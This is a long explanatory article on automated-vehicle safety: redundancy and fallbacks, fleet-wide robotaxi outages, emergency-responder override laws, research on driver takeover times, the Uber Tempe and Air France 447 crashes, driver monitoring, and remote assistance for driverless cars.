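| Braking | The driver's foot still applies some hydraulic pressure | A second brake actuator with its own control unit |
| Steering | The driver can turn the wheel without power assistance | A second motor, or one motor with two separate sets of windings and electronics |
| Power | The driver can coast to the roadside | Two supplies, separated so that a short circuit in one does not drain the other |
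| Computing | The driver sees and decides | A second computer with access to enough working sensors |

Waymo's safety reports describe backups for all four, including a second computer that runs constantly and can stop the car if the main one fails.

The backup needs to last only long enough to reach safety, and a car should end its trip even if its backup is working, because the risk of a second failure grows with driving time. Suppose each of two steering systems fails once in 100,000 hours and one has just failed. If the car reaches an exit in two minutes, the chance that the other fails on the way is one in 3 million. If the car keeps driving for ten hours, the chance rises to one in 10,000.

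The calculation assumes the backup was working in the first place. Suppose the backup fails silently at the same rate and the car tests it at the start of each ten-hour day. On average, there is a one in 20,000 chance that it is already broken when the car needs it. If a mechanic tests it only once a year, the chance is about one in 55.

As with runtime monitors, a shared cause can make both systems fail at once, such as water reaching two connectors in the same compartment. A June 2026 amendment to the UN technical regulation, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures, including its fallback, redundancy and diversity of systems. UNECE's *UN R13-H* (2026) proposes requirements for secondary and parking brakes on cars with automated driving systems.

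Redundancy adds cost, and stopping in place may be good enough for a shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h on a closed campus. On a motorway, a vehicle without that redundancy would leave its passengers stopped in a live lane.

### When a whole fleet stops

A single fault in a company's central systems can stop many cars at once. This happened to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, as The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reported.

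In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and his 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

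Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. As of September, Baidu had not published the cause or its fixes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

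If this explanation is right, the cars' fallback may have worked as intended, and the problem was its design. A car that loses its data connection can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake, so it should be able to reach the roadside by itself. A mandatory Chinese standard, which its drafters completed in June and submitted for approval, would require this. According to the same column, the driving system would have to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with on-board equipment.

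China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles after the stoppage (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026) and authorised robotaxis again in July (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, 2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly the suburbs.

A smaller case occurred in the United States in June 2022, when nearly 60 Cruise cars in San Francisco lost contact with a company server over about 90 minutes, according to internal messages that *Wired* obtained. A power cut that disabled traffic lights caused a larger stoppage in the city on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation for California legislators.

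Tests of one car at a time can miss the danger of many cars stopping at once. One car stopped in its lane may delay a few dozen people, but a hundred stopped together can close several main roads. The company then has to recover all of them while its own systems are down or its remote staff are overloaded.

### Blocked emergency crews

During the San Francisco power cut, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) told the committee that the cars had blocked fire engines and ambulances. Since 1 July 2026, California law has required companies to run an emergency line whose staff answer within 30 seconds, and to fit cars with a two-way voice link for responders at the scene.

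Texas also tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The underlying 2025 state law also requires driverless vehicles to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if their driving system fails. An emergency response plan gives fire crews a contact and instructions for disabling the car, but it does not guarantee that anyone can move the car quickly.

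California's Senate Bill 1246 went further. The version analysed in June would have required every driverless commercial vehicle to have a manual override inside, which responders, tow operators and the company's technicians could use to disable the vehicle, turn it off, or put it in neutral and push it away. The California Highway Patrol would have approved the override systems and the training to use them. By July, the bill would have let manufacturers choose between an override in the vehicle and a remote means of putting it in neutral, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

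The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) sets out the final terms. For commercial vehicles without manual controls, the company's remote staff must be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as a responder directs, or switch it off. Manufacturers must still provide training and written guidance, which the state's police standards commission will approve. If a fault affects the whole fleet and may create a traffic hazard or obstruct an emergency response, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its vehicles are. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to any vehicles it cannot recover remotely.

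Companies face fines of up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The fine gives companies a reason to hire technicians, but it does little for a crew already waiting at a fire, where half an hour is a long time.

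Supporters argued that the public was doing the companies' work. Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to provide help at the scene. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which opposed the bill, wanted the state to first see how its other new rules worked.

In its analysis, the committee agreed with the industry on some points. It considered a fixed arrival time for technicians unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable, and noted that some data requirements duplicated existing rules. It also warned that federal law might preempt a state requirement for the design of a manual override. The enacted law avoids part of that problem by specifying what remote staff must be able to do.

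However, it also makes the override depend on a data connection. In a stoppage like the one in Wuhan, remote staff might be unable to put any car in neutral, and a firefighter beside a car would have to wait for a technician. A physical control would still work if it was mechanical or the car had power. Thieves or pranksters might also use it, so it would need a lock that trained crews could open quickly.

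### Vehicles without steering wheels or brake pedals

Manufacturers are also starting to remove the controls that a person would need to take over. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in vehicles without steering wheels. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of these vehicles over two years, but it still needed state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). In June, NHTSA proposed a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals, but the rule was still pending at the end of July.

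NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency was removing "unnecessary barriers to innovation" while keeping strong enforcement. There is also a safety argument for this, because a passenger in a robotaxi may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive, and could cause a crash by grabbing the wheel.

The best argument for keeping manual controls is that they let a person move the car after it has stopped. A police officer can get into a stranded car with a steering wheel and, once the automated system is off, drive it out of the way. If the car has no steering wheel, the officer needs working remote assistance, a company technician or a tow truck. A car without manual controls therefore needs a more reliable fallback, and its manufacturer should have to show that the car can reach a safe place after any likely fault.

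A driverless vehicle can have manual controls other than a steering wheel. The European rules already allow a person within 10 metres to move the vehicle by remote control at walking pace. If the controller connected directly to the vehicle, a trained crew could use it even when the mobile network was down.

The UN braking proposal would let manufacturers disable the brake controls while the automated system is driving, so even in a car with a brake pedal, a passenger might not be able to brake.

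## Handing control back to the driver

Level 3 cars keep their steering wheel and brake pedal because their safety case depends on the fallback user, who may be reading or watching a film when the takeover request comes. A Level 3 car may hand over control at motorway speed, whereas the EU's dual-mode driverless vehicles change mode only at a standstill.

Researchers have mostly measured the handover by timing the driver's first action, which usually comes within a few seconds. Drivers take longer to regain good control of the car, which affects how much warning the car should give.

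### From the request to stable driving

A driver who is reading on a phone must notice the request to take over, look up, put the phone down, and move their hands and feet to the controls. They also have to understand the traffic around them to choose a manoeuvre, and they may take longer still to steer as steadily as usual. These stages overlap, and drivers go through them in different orders.

In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) filmed 30 drivers on public roads. A second driver, hidden in the back seat, steered the car so that it seemed to drive itself. Each participant received four takeover requests, each after five or six minutes of apparent automation. After 72% of the requests, the driver looked first at the instrument panel, where the request appeared. Everyone switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but 5% did so without looking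 at the road ahead. It took 15 seconds after the request for drivers to watch the road as much as they did in ordinary driving.

The first action comes early because it requires little knowledge. Drivers can grip the wheel without knowing whether there is a car beside them. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and noted that the time drivers need to ready their hands and feet varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is partly a reflex. To change lanes safely, however, a driver needs to know the positions and speeds of several vehicles, which takes more than one glance.

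Steering also takes time to settle. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for 10 seconds. In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then many over the next 10 to 15 seconds. Their steering stabilised only after 35 to 40 seconds.

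Drivers did better when they could predict the switch-off. They looked at the road more consistently and drove slightly faster, averaging 32.8 metres per second against 31.4 when they could not. The 40 seconds is better evidence of how long drivers take to return to normal driving than of how long they need before they can avoid an obstacle, because a driver who makes more corrections than usual is not necessarily about to crash.

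A fast response can even be a bad sign, because drivers with very little time may brake or swerve too hard. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), a paper on scents as an early warning, cites several experiments in which quick first responses went with poorer control of speed or lane position. A manufacturer that designed its warnings only to shorten the first response could therefore make takeovers worse.

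### How long the first action takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The experiments produced 520 average times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds overall.

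Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly. The table shows how much each change lengthened or shortened the average takeover time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
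| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to a visual request, or used instead of one* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration added to a visual request, or used instead of one* | −1.41 s |

\* Based on five or fewer experiments.

Some of these effects suggest simple improvements. A car can sound a chime as well as show a message, and it can let drivers watch a film on a fixed screen but not on a handheld phone. The benefit of practice is harder to keep, because a good Level 3 system rarely needs to hand over control, so drivers get little of it.

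The overall average of 2.72 seconds measures only the time to a driver's first action, and because it is an average of averages, many drivers took longer. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* misuses the figure by describing it as the minimum time a driver generally needs to regain control safely. Martens and Zhang (2020) pointed out in a talk about the results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A safety engineer therefore needs to know most about the slowest drivers, and an average doesn't show how long they took.

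Conditions that slow drivers down also make their takeover times vary more. Across experiments, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average time and the standard deviation. If phone use adds a second to the average, it probably adds more than a second for the slowest drivers.

Drivers also take longer when nothing forces them to hurry. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when urgency was low. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any emergency, as they might before leaving a motorway. They took much longer than drivers in earlier research on urgent takeovers. When they were reading a newspaper, they were slower and their times varied more.

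Drivers who took these longer times may have been able to act faster. Someone who finishes a sentence before taking the wheel may have judged correctly that there was time. But the car can't distinguish a driver who is choosing to wait from one who has not understood the request, so its designers have to allow for both. Neville Stanton argued in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should allow for the full range of response times instead of relying on the mean or median.

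### Evidence from simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators let researchers test emergencies without endangering anyone, but drivers know that a simulated crash will not hurt them, and the simulator may not reproduce the forces they would feel on the road.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, compared non-urgent takeovers by 26 drivers in a simulator with those by 12 drivers in a Tesla on British motorways.

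| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The Tesla drivers on the motorway took back control faster than the drivers in the simulator, but the difference can't be attributed to the real road alone. The Tesla drivers had extra driver training and a safety driver beside them, and they knew they were still responsible for the car. They could also take over by braking or steering, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a screen. A Level 3 driver absorbed in a film would probably be slower than the Tesla drivers.

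Professional test drivers are faster still. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four companies, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. Test drivers are paid to watch for problems, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a customer would respond.

Pipkorn's test-track experiments were more encouraging than most simulator research. Drivers followed another car for 30 minutes, until that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary object. The takeover request came either 9 or 18 seconds before their car would have reached the object, which was about 6 or 15 seconds before the object came into view. Nobody hit it, and drivers who got the earlier request often braked before they could see it.

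In a typical simulator study, the request and the hazard appear together, with seven seconds or less before a crash. In that time, drivers must put down what they are holding and avoid the obstacle. Pipkorn argues that researchers may have attributed some of the resulting crashes to poor awareness when the drivers were still getting their hands on the wheel. The track results show that drivers can respond well after an early request, but not what happens after a late one. All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, although none helped to develop automated driving.

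Some cars give late warnings. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that issued takeover requests only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Even the quickest group in the 129 experiments took 0.69 seconds on average to respond, so a driver who relied on these warnings would almost certainly have been too late.

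Recordings of everyday driving could eventually show how customers behave after months with the same car. They are harder to interpret because drivers often intervene without being asked, and nobody knows exactly when they noticed the problem. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) therefore measures when the driver first acted relative to when the assistance switched off. This shows the order of actions, but not how long the driver took to recognise the danger.

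### The ten-second allowance in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 system that carmakers have sold in Europe. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It normally may not do so until at least ten seconds after the request, but it may begin earlier after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds.

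For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing. A car that held 130 km/h during the ten seconds would travel 361 metres, and braking at 4 m/s² would take another 163 metres. It would therefore have to issue the request at least 524 metres in advance.

The car cannot always detect a hazard that early. Its software must therefore keep handling the driving during the ten seconds before the car starts to stop, and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. This makes the regulation safer than the usual simulator scenario, in which the car hits the obstacle if the driver reacts too slowly.

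The share of drivers who can take over in ten seconds depends on what counts as having taken over. If the first deliberate action is enough, the allowance covers nearly everyone. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, which a log-normal distribution describes fairly well. For a mean m and standard deviation s, its parameters are

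σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

This gives σ ≈ 0.41 and μ ≈ 1.38. The logarithm of ten seconds is about 2.26 standard deviations above μ, so about 1.2% of these drivers would need more than ten seconds, compared with about 0.8% of the younger drivers in the same experiment.

The evidence from real roads is consistent with this but too limited to confirm it. All 30 of Pipkorn's drivers met the ten-second limit, but if one driver in ten were too slow, a sample of 30 would still have a 4% chance of including none of them. In the British motorway trial, at least one of roughly 140 takeovers took longer than ten seconds, but the researchers had told drivers to wait until they felt safe.

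A small percentage also adds up over a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each issued two takeover requests a day and drivers responded too slowly to 1.2% of them, about 2,400 cars a day would begin an automatic stop. Drivers could still take over during the stop, but some cars would come to rest on a motorway.

Stricter definitions give a much worse result.

| What counts as having taken over | Typical time | Distance at 130 km/h | Within ten seconds? |
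|---|---|---|---|
| First deliberate action (older drivers who were reading) | 4.3 s | 156 m | About 99% of drivers |
| Watching the road as much as in manual driving | 15 s | 542 m | Not on average |
| Stable steering | 35–40 s | 1,264–1,444 m | Not on average |

The last two rows come from one road experiment and one simulator experiment, so the exact times could differ in other cars. The regulation may be right not to wait for perfectly stable steering, because a driver who is watching the road can improve while driving. But once the driver has taken over, the automated system is no longer responsible, even if the driver's attention has not fully recovered.

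Allowing more time would help some drivers, but Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve with more time only up to a point, and then get worse. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm or return to what they were doing. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers waited almost 20 seconds on average before taking over.

Liang and her co-authors suggest that cars should adjust how much time they give the driver to take over, by predicting how long the driver will need and adding a buffer. A car could then give a driver holding a phone more time than one watching the road. The prediction would need to be accurate for unusually slow drivers, who are the hardest to predict. It also cannot give the driver more time when a hazard is unexpected.

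### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which is often the hardest part.

The operator also loses the practice needed to take over. Manual skills get worse with disuse, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Automation usually hands over control when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. Doctors who rely on diagnostic software may lose skills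 in a similar way.

She also argued that an operator whose only job is to watch reliable automation is likely to miss the moment when it fails. Experiments since the 1940s had shown that even motivated people can watch effectively for a rare event for only about half an hour.

The supervision problem applies most directly to Level 2 cars, because the driver has to keep watching. Level 3 drivers do not have to watch, but they know less about the traffic when they start to take over. Drivers lose practice at both levels, and they lose more as the software improves. A driver who has to take over once a week gets about 50 chances to practice a year, but one who has to take over once a year may have forgotten what the warning looks like.

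Car drivers are in some ways better off than Bainbridge's plant operators. Most of them still drive manually on ordinary roads, so they keep up their basic steering and braking skills. They can also often slow down safely, while the operator of a chemical plant may have no equivalent fallback. But drivers are likely to lose practice in the conditions that the software handles badly, such as confusing roadworks at high speed.

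Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Airlines can send pilots to a simulator every few months, but carmakers cannot require the same of their customers. A car could, however, let drivers practice taking over on an empty stretch of road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a safety operator whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Each time, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

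The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact, steered just before it and braked only afterwards. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, too late for a handover.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph. At that speed, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 62 metres to stop. The car had detected Herzberg at about 110 metres, though in the dark a human driver might have seen her later than the car did. The safety board still concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

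Uber had made lapses of this kind more likely. A few months earlier, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing them. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

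Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits this case only partly. The operator took most of the legal blame for a failure that also involved Uber's software and management, but she had working controls and several seconds to use them. Her job made it hard to stay attentive, because Uber relied on her to watch for hours while nothing happened on nearly every trip.

### Air France Flight 447

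On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two pilots in the cockpit took the controls within seconds, an excellent response by the usual measure of takeover time.

The pilot then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The speed readings came back in less than a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea about four minutes and 20 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

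The pilots had much more time than a Level 3 driver would have, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped because the computer rejected the extremely low speed readings as invalid. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so the system was discouraging the correct action.

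French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, because the automation normally flew that part of the trip and the crew took over only when the instruments had failed. Poor information and lack of practice made each other worse. A car that hands over control because its camera is blocked should therefore tell the driver what has failed and what still works, preferably in a few words the driver can understand at a glance.

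### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers mainly address these problems by monitoring the driver as well as the road. A camera can detect closed eyes or a long look at a phone, and the car can respond before a takeover becomes necessary.

UN Regulation 157 requires the car to make two separate checks, one of which is whether the driver is available while the car is driving. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two signs of alertness in the past 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of the controls. A person watching a film can pass this check. If the car detects fewer than two signs, it warns the driver and, if there is still no response, issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

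If the driver takes hold of the wheel at the handover without steering or braking, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or mirrors. In Pipkorn's study, 5% of drivers switched off the automation without looking ahead. Pipkorn recommends that cars prevent this, and such a check would help.

The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving systems also use gaze to judge whether a fallback user is ready. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal in May reworded one criterion so that the user's gaze must be directed to the "driving task relevant area". This wording is more flexible than requiring the user to look straight ahead, because a driver about to change lanes should be looking in a mirror. It also makes readiness harder to assess, since the relevant area depends on what the driver needs to do next.

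Where a driver looks is only indirect evidence of what they understand. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 assistance, states that monitoring systems cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement directly. A driver who stares at the road while thinking about work may look attentive.

In Pipkorn's first experiment, 76 people supervised a very reliable assisted-driving system on a test track for 30 minutes before the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary vehicle or a large garbage bag. The system did not react and gave no warning. Victor and colleagues (2018), who first reported the results, found that 21 people crashed, even though they were looking at the object. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer earlier. All 21 had said they trusted the system highly, and many had expected it to avoid the object.

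Nobody crashed when drivers faced the same type of hazard but received a takeover request in advance. The request made it clear that avoiding the object was now their job, which neither the hands-on rule nor the reminders to supervise had made clear enough. This is good evidence for early requests, but they cannot help when the software fails to detect that the driver needs to take over.

Monitoring can change where people look. Merat and colleagues tested automation that switched off when drivers looked away. By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road, and only one driver triggered all nine possible switch-offs. But switching off also gave drivers control when they were least prepared, and their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. A safer system would keep driving while it warned an inattentive driver, and stop the car if nobody responded.

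Stronger consequences may also work better than reminders. Pipkorn cites an experiment that required drivers who ignored warnings to hold the wheel or reactivate the system, and it had better results when the car drifted out of its lane. But a lane drift may be easier to handle than an obstacle, because a driver already holding the wheel can feel the car move.

The evidence for monitoring is therefore stronger for detecting people who are asleep or looking away than for making sure that they can drive well. Sleepiness is still worth detecting. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* cites many studies in which long periods of automated driving made people sleepier, especially on monotonous roads, where Level 3 systems are easiest to use.

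### Falling back to assisted driving

A car could also make the handover less abrupt by continuing to help with steering and speed. In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed that the UN rules permit an automated driving system to fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The driver would become responsible for the car but would not have to take over all the driving at once. Regulation 157 does not let the automated system switch automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed.

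Lane-keeping assistance could prevent a drift into the next lane during the first 40 seconds after a handover, when steering is least stable. The main objection to the proposal is that the driver may not notice the handover. If the car continues to steer, a driver who has been watching a film may assume that it is still detecting obstacles too. The drivers in Pipkorn's study who hit the stationary object were using this kind of assistance, and they had been supervising it from the start.

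In January 2026, the working party sent amended drafts to the UN forum on vehicle rules. In March, according to UNECE, some provisions were still in square brackets, meaning that countries had not settled them. The forum voted for a text in June, but it is unclear whether that text allows the proposed change. If a car falls back to assistance, the driver should probably have to confirm the new mode, and the car should check that the driver is watching the road before responsibility passes to them.

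### Level 3 cars on the market

Few people have owned a car that can legally issue a takeover request. Audi developed a Level 3 traffic-jam system for its A8 but abandoned it in 2020, citing the lack of a legal framework. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan starting in 2021.

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022. It worked at up to 60 km/h, which the company later raised to 95 km/h, still well below the regulation's limit of 130 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for traffic moving at up to 60 km/h. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, had shelved its own system because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because of low demand and high development costs.

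In the United States, Mercedes received permission to offer Drive Pilot in Nevada and California at speeds of up to 40 mph. General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would introduce "eyes-off" motorway driving in 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac.

China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. A Changan car may drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox car may do so at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. The approvals were for trials by designated fleet operators, so private buyers could not yet use the systems.

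The low speed limits make takeovers easier, because a car at 60 km/h travels only 167 metres in ten seconds. They also make the systems less useful, since most motorway driving is faster. Many carmakers have concentrated instead on Level 2 systems that steer and change lanes at full motorway speed. These are cheaper to develop and leave the driver responsible, but they rely on people to keep watching software that rarely fails, which the operator in Tempe failed to do.

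## Remote staff who assist driverless cars

When a driverless taxi's software cannot resolve a situation, the car sends a request for help to a remote office, since nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. An employee who may be thousands of miles away looks at the scene and responds. The software keeps steering and braking throughout, so no distracted driver has to regain control at speed, but the employee's response must be right and arrive in time.

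### From the car's question to its decision

Waymo's software sends a request whenever a person's view might help, even if the car could proceed without it. A dispatch system assigns the request to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that the software resolves the "vast majority" of requests before anyone answers.

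The letter also describes a request that an agent did answer. The agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. After such an exchange, the agent returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city.

Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they send a request to a remote agent. The car sends its own plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. In 2022, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions. The company says better lane-changing software has cut that share to about 6%. The share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew, so these figures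 don't show how many requests Motional avoided.

Most requests take an agent only a few seconds, but some incidents take much longer. A senior Waymo team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who had minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

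A person who checks the scene before the car moves could prevent a repeat of the Cruise crash, in which a taxi dragged a woman while pulling over. However, Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without confirmation from staff. If nobody has confirmed that the way is clear, the car's software has to establish that no one is underneath.

### Remote driving and delay

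These exchanges are all remote assistance, in which the software keeps driving. In remote driving, any connection delay increases the car's stopping distance.

Suppose the video takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver, the driver takes one second to react, and the command takes another 250 milliseconds to reach the car. The car then travels for 1.5 seconds before it starts to brake. The table adds the braking distance at a deceleration of 4 m/s².

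| Speed | Distance before braking starts | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 20 m | 22.5 m | 42.6 m |
| 10 mph | 6.7 m | 2.5 m | 9.2 m |
| 2 mph | 1.3 m | 0.1 m | 1.4 m |

Connection delay accounts for a third of the distance the car travels before braking, and the driver's reaction time accounts for the rest. Lowering the car's speed would therefore help more than a faster network.

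This explains why Waymo limits its emergency tool to 2 mph and Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph. Tesla is the only company Markey questioned that allows remote driving. At 10 mph, a car would travel about one and a half car lengths before the remote driver braked, so a child who stepped out 5 metres ahead would depend on the car's own sensors. Tesla told Markey in a letter that it limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection before accepting commands, but did not mention there whether automatic braking stays active.

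Network delay matters less for advice, because a person needs several seconds to understand a scene and choose an answer, and an extra tenth of a second adds little. The bigger risk is that the scene changes in those seconds. Cones that close a lane will probably still be there when the answer arrives, but a traffic light may have changed. If a request concerns something that can change quickly, the car should check again before it moves.

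### Markey's investigation

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. May Mobility said that companies' figures aren't comparable. These are fair objections to ranking companies by a single number, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests the software resolves by itself.

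Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on how often its agents answer requests from cars. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or one for every 3 miles. The true rate must be lower, and could be a tenth or a thousandth of that.

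The companies' answers on delay also varied.

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, with a worst case of 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms in the other direction |
| Zoox | Worst case of 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | No figure |

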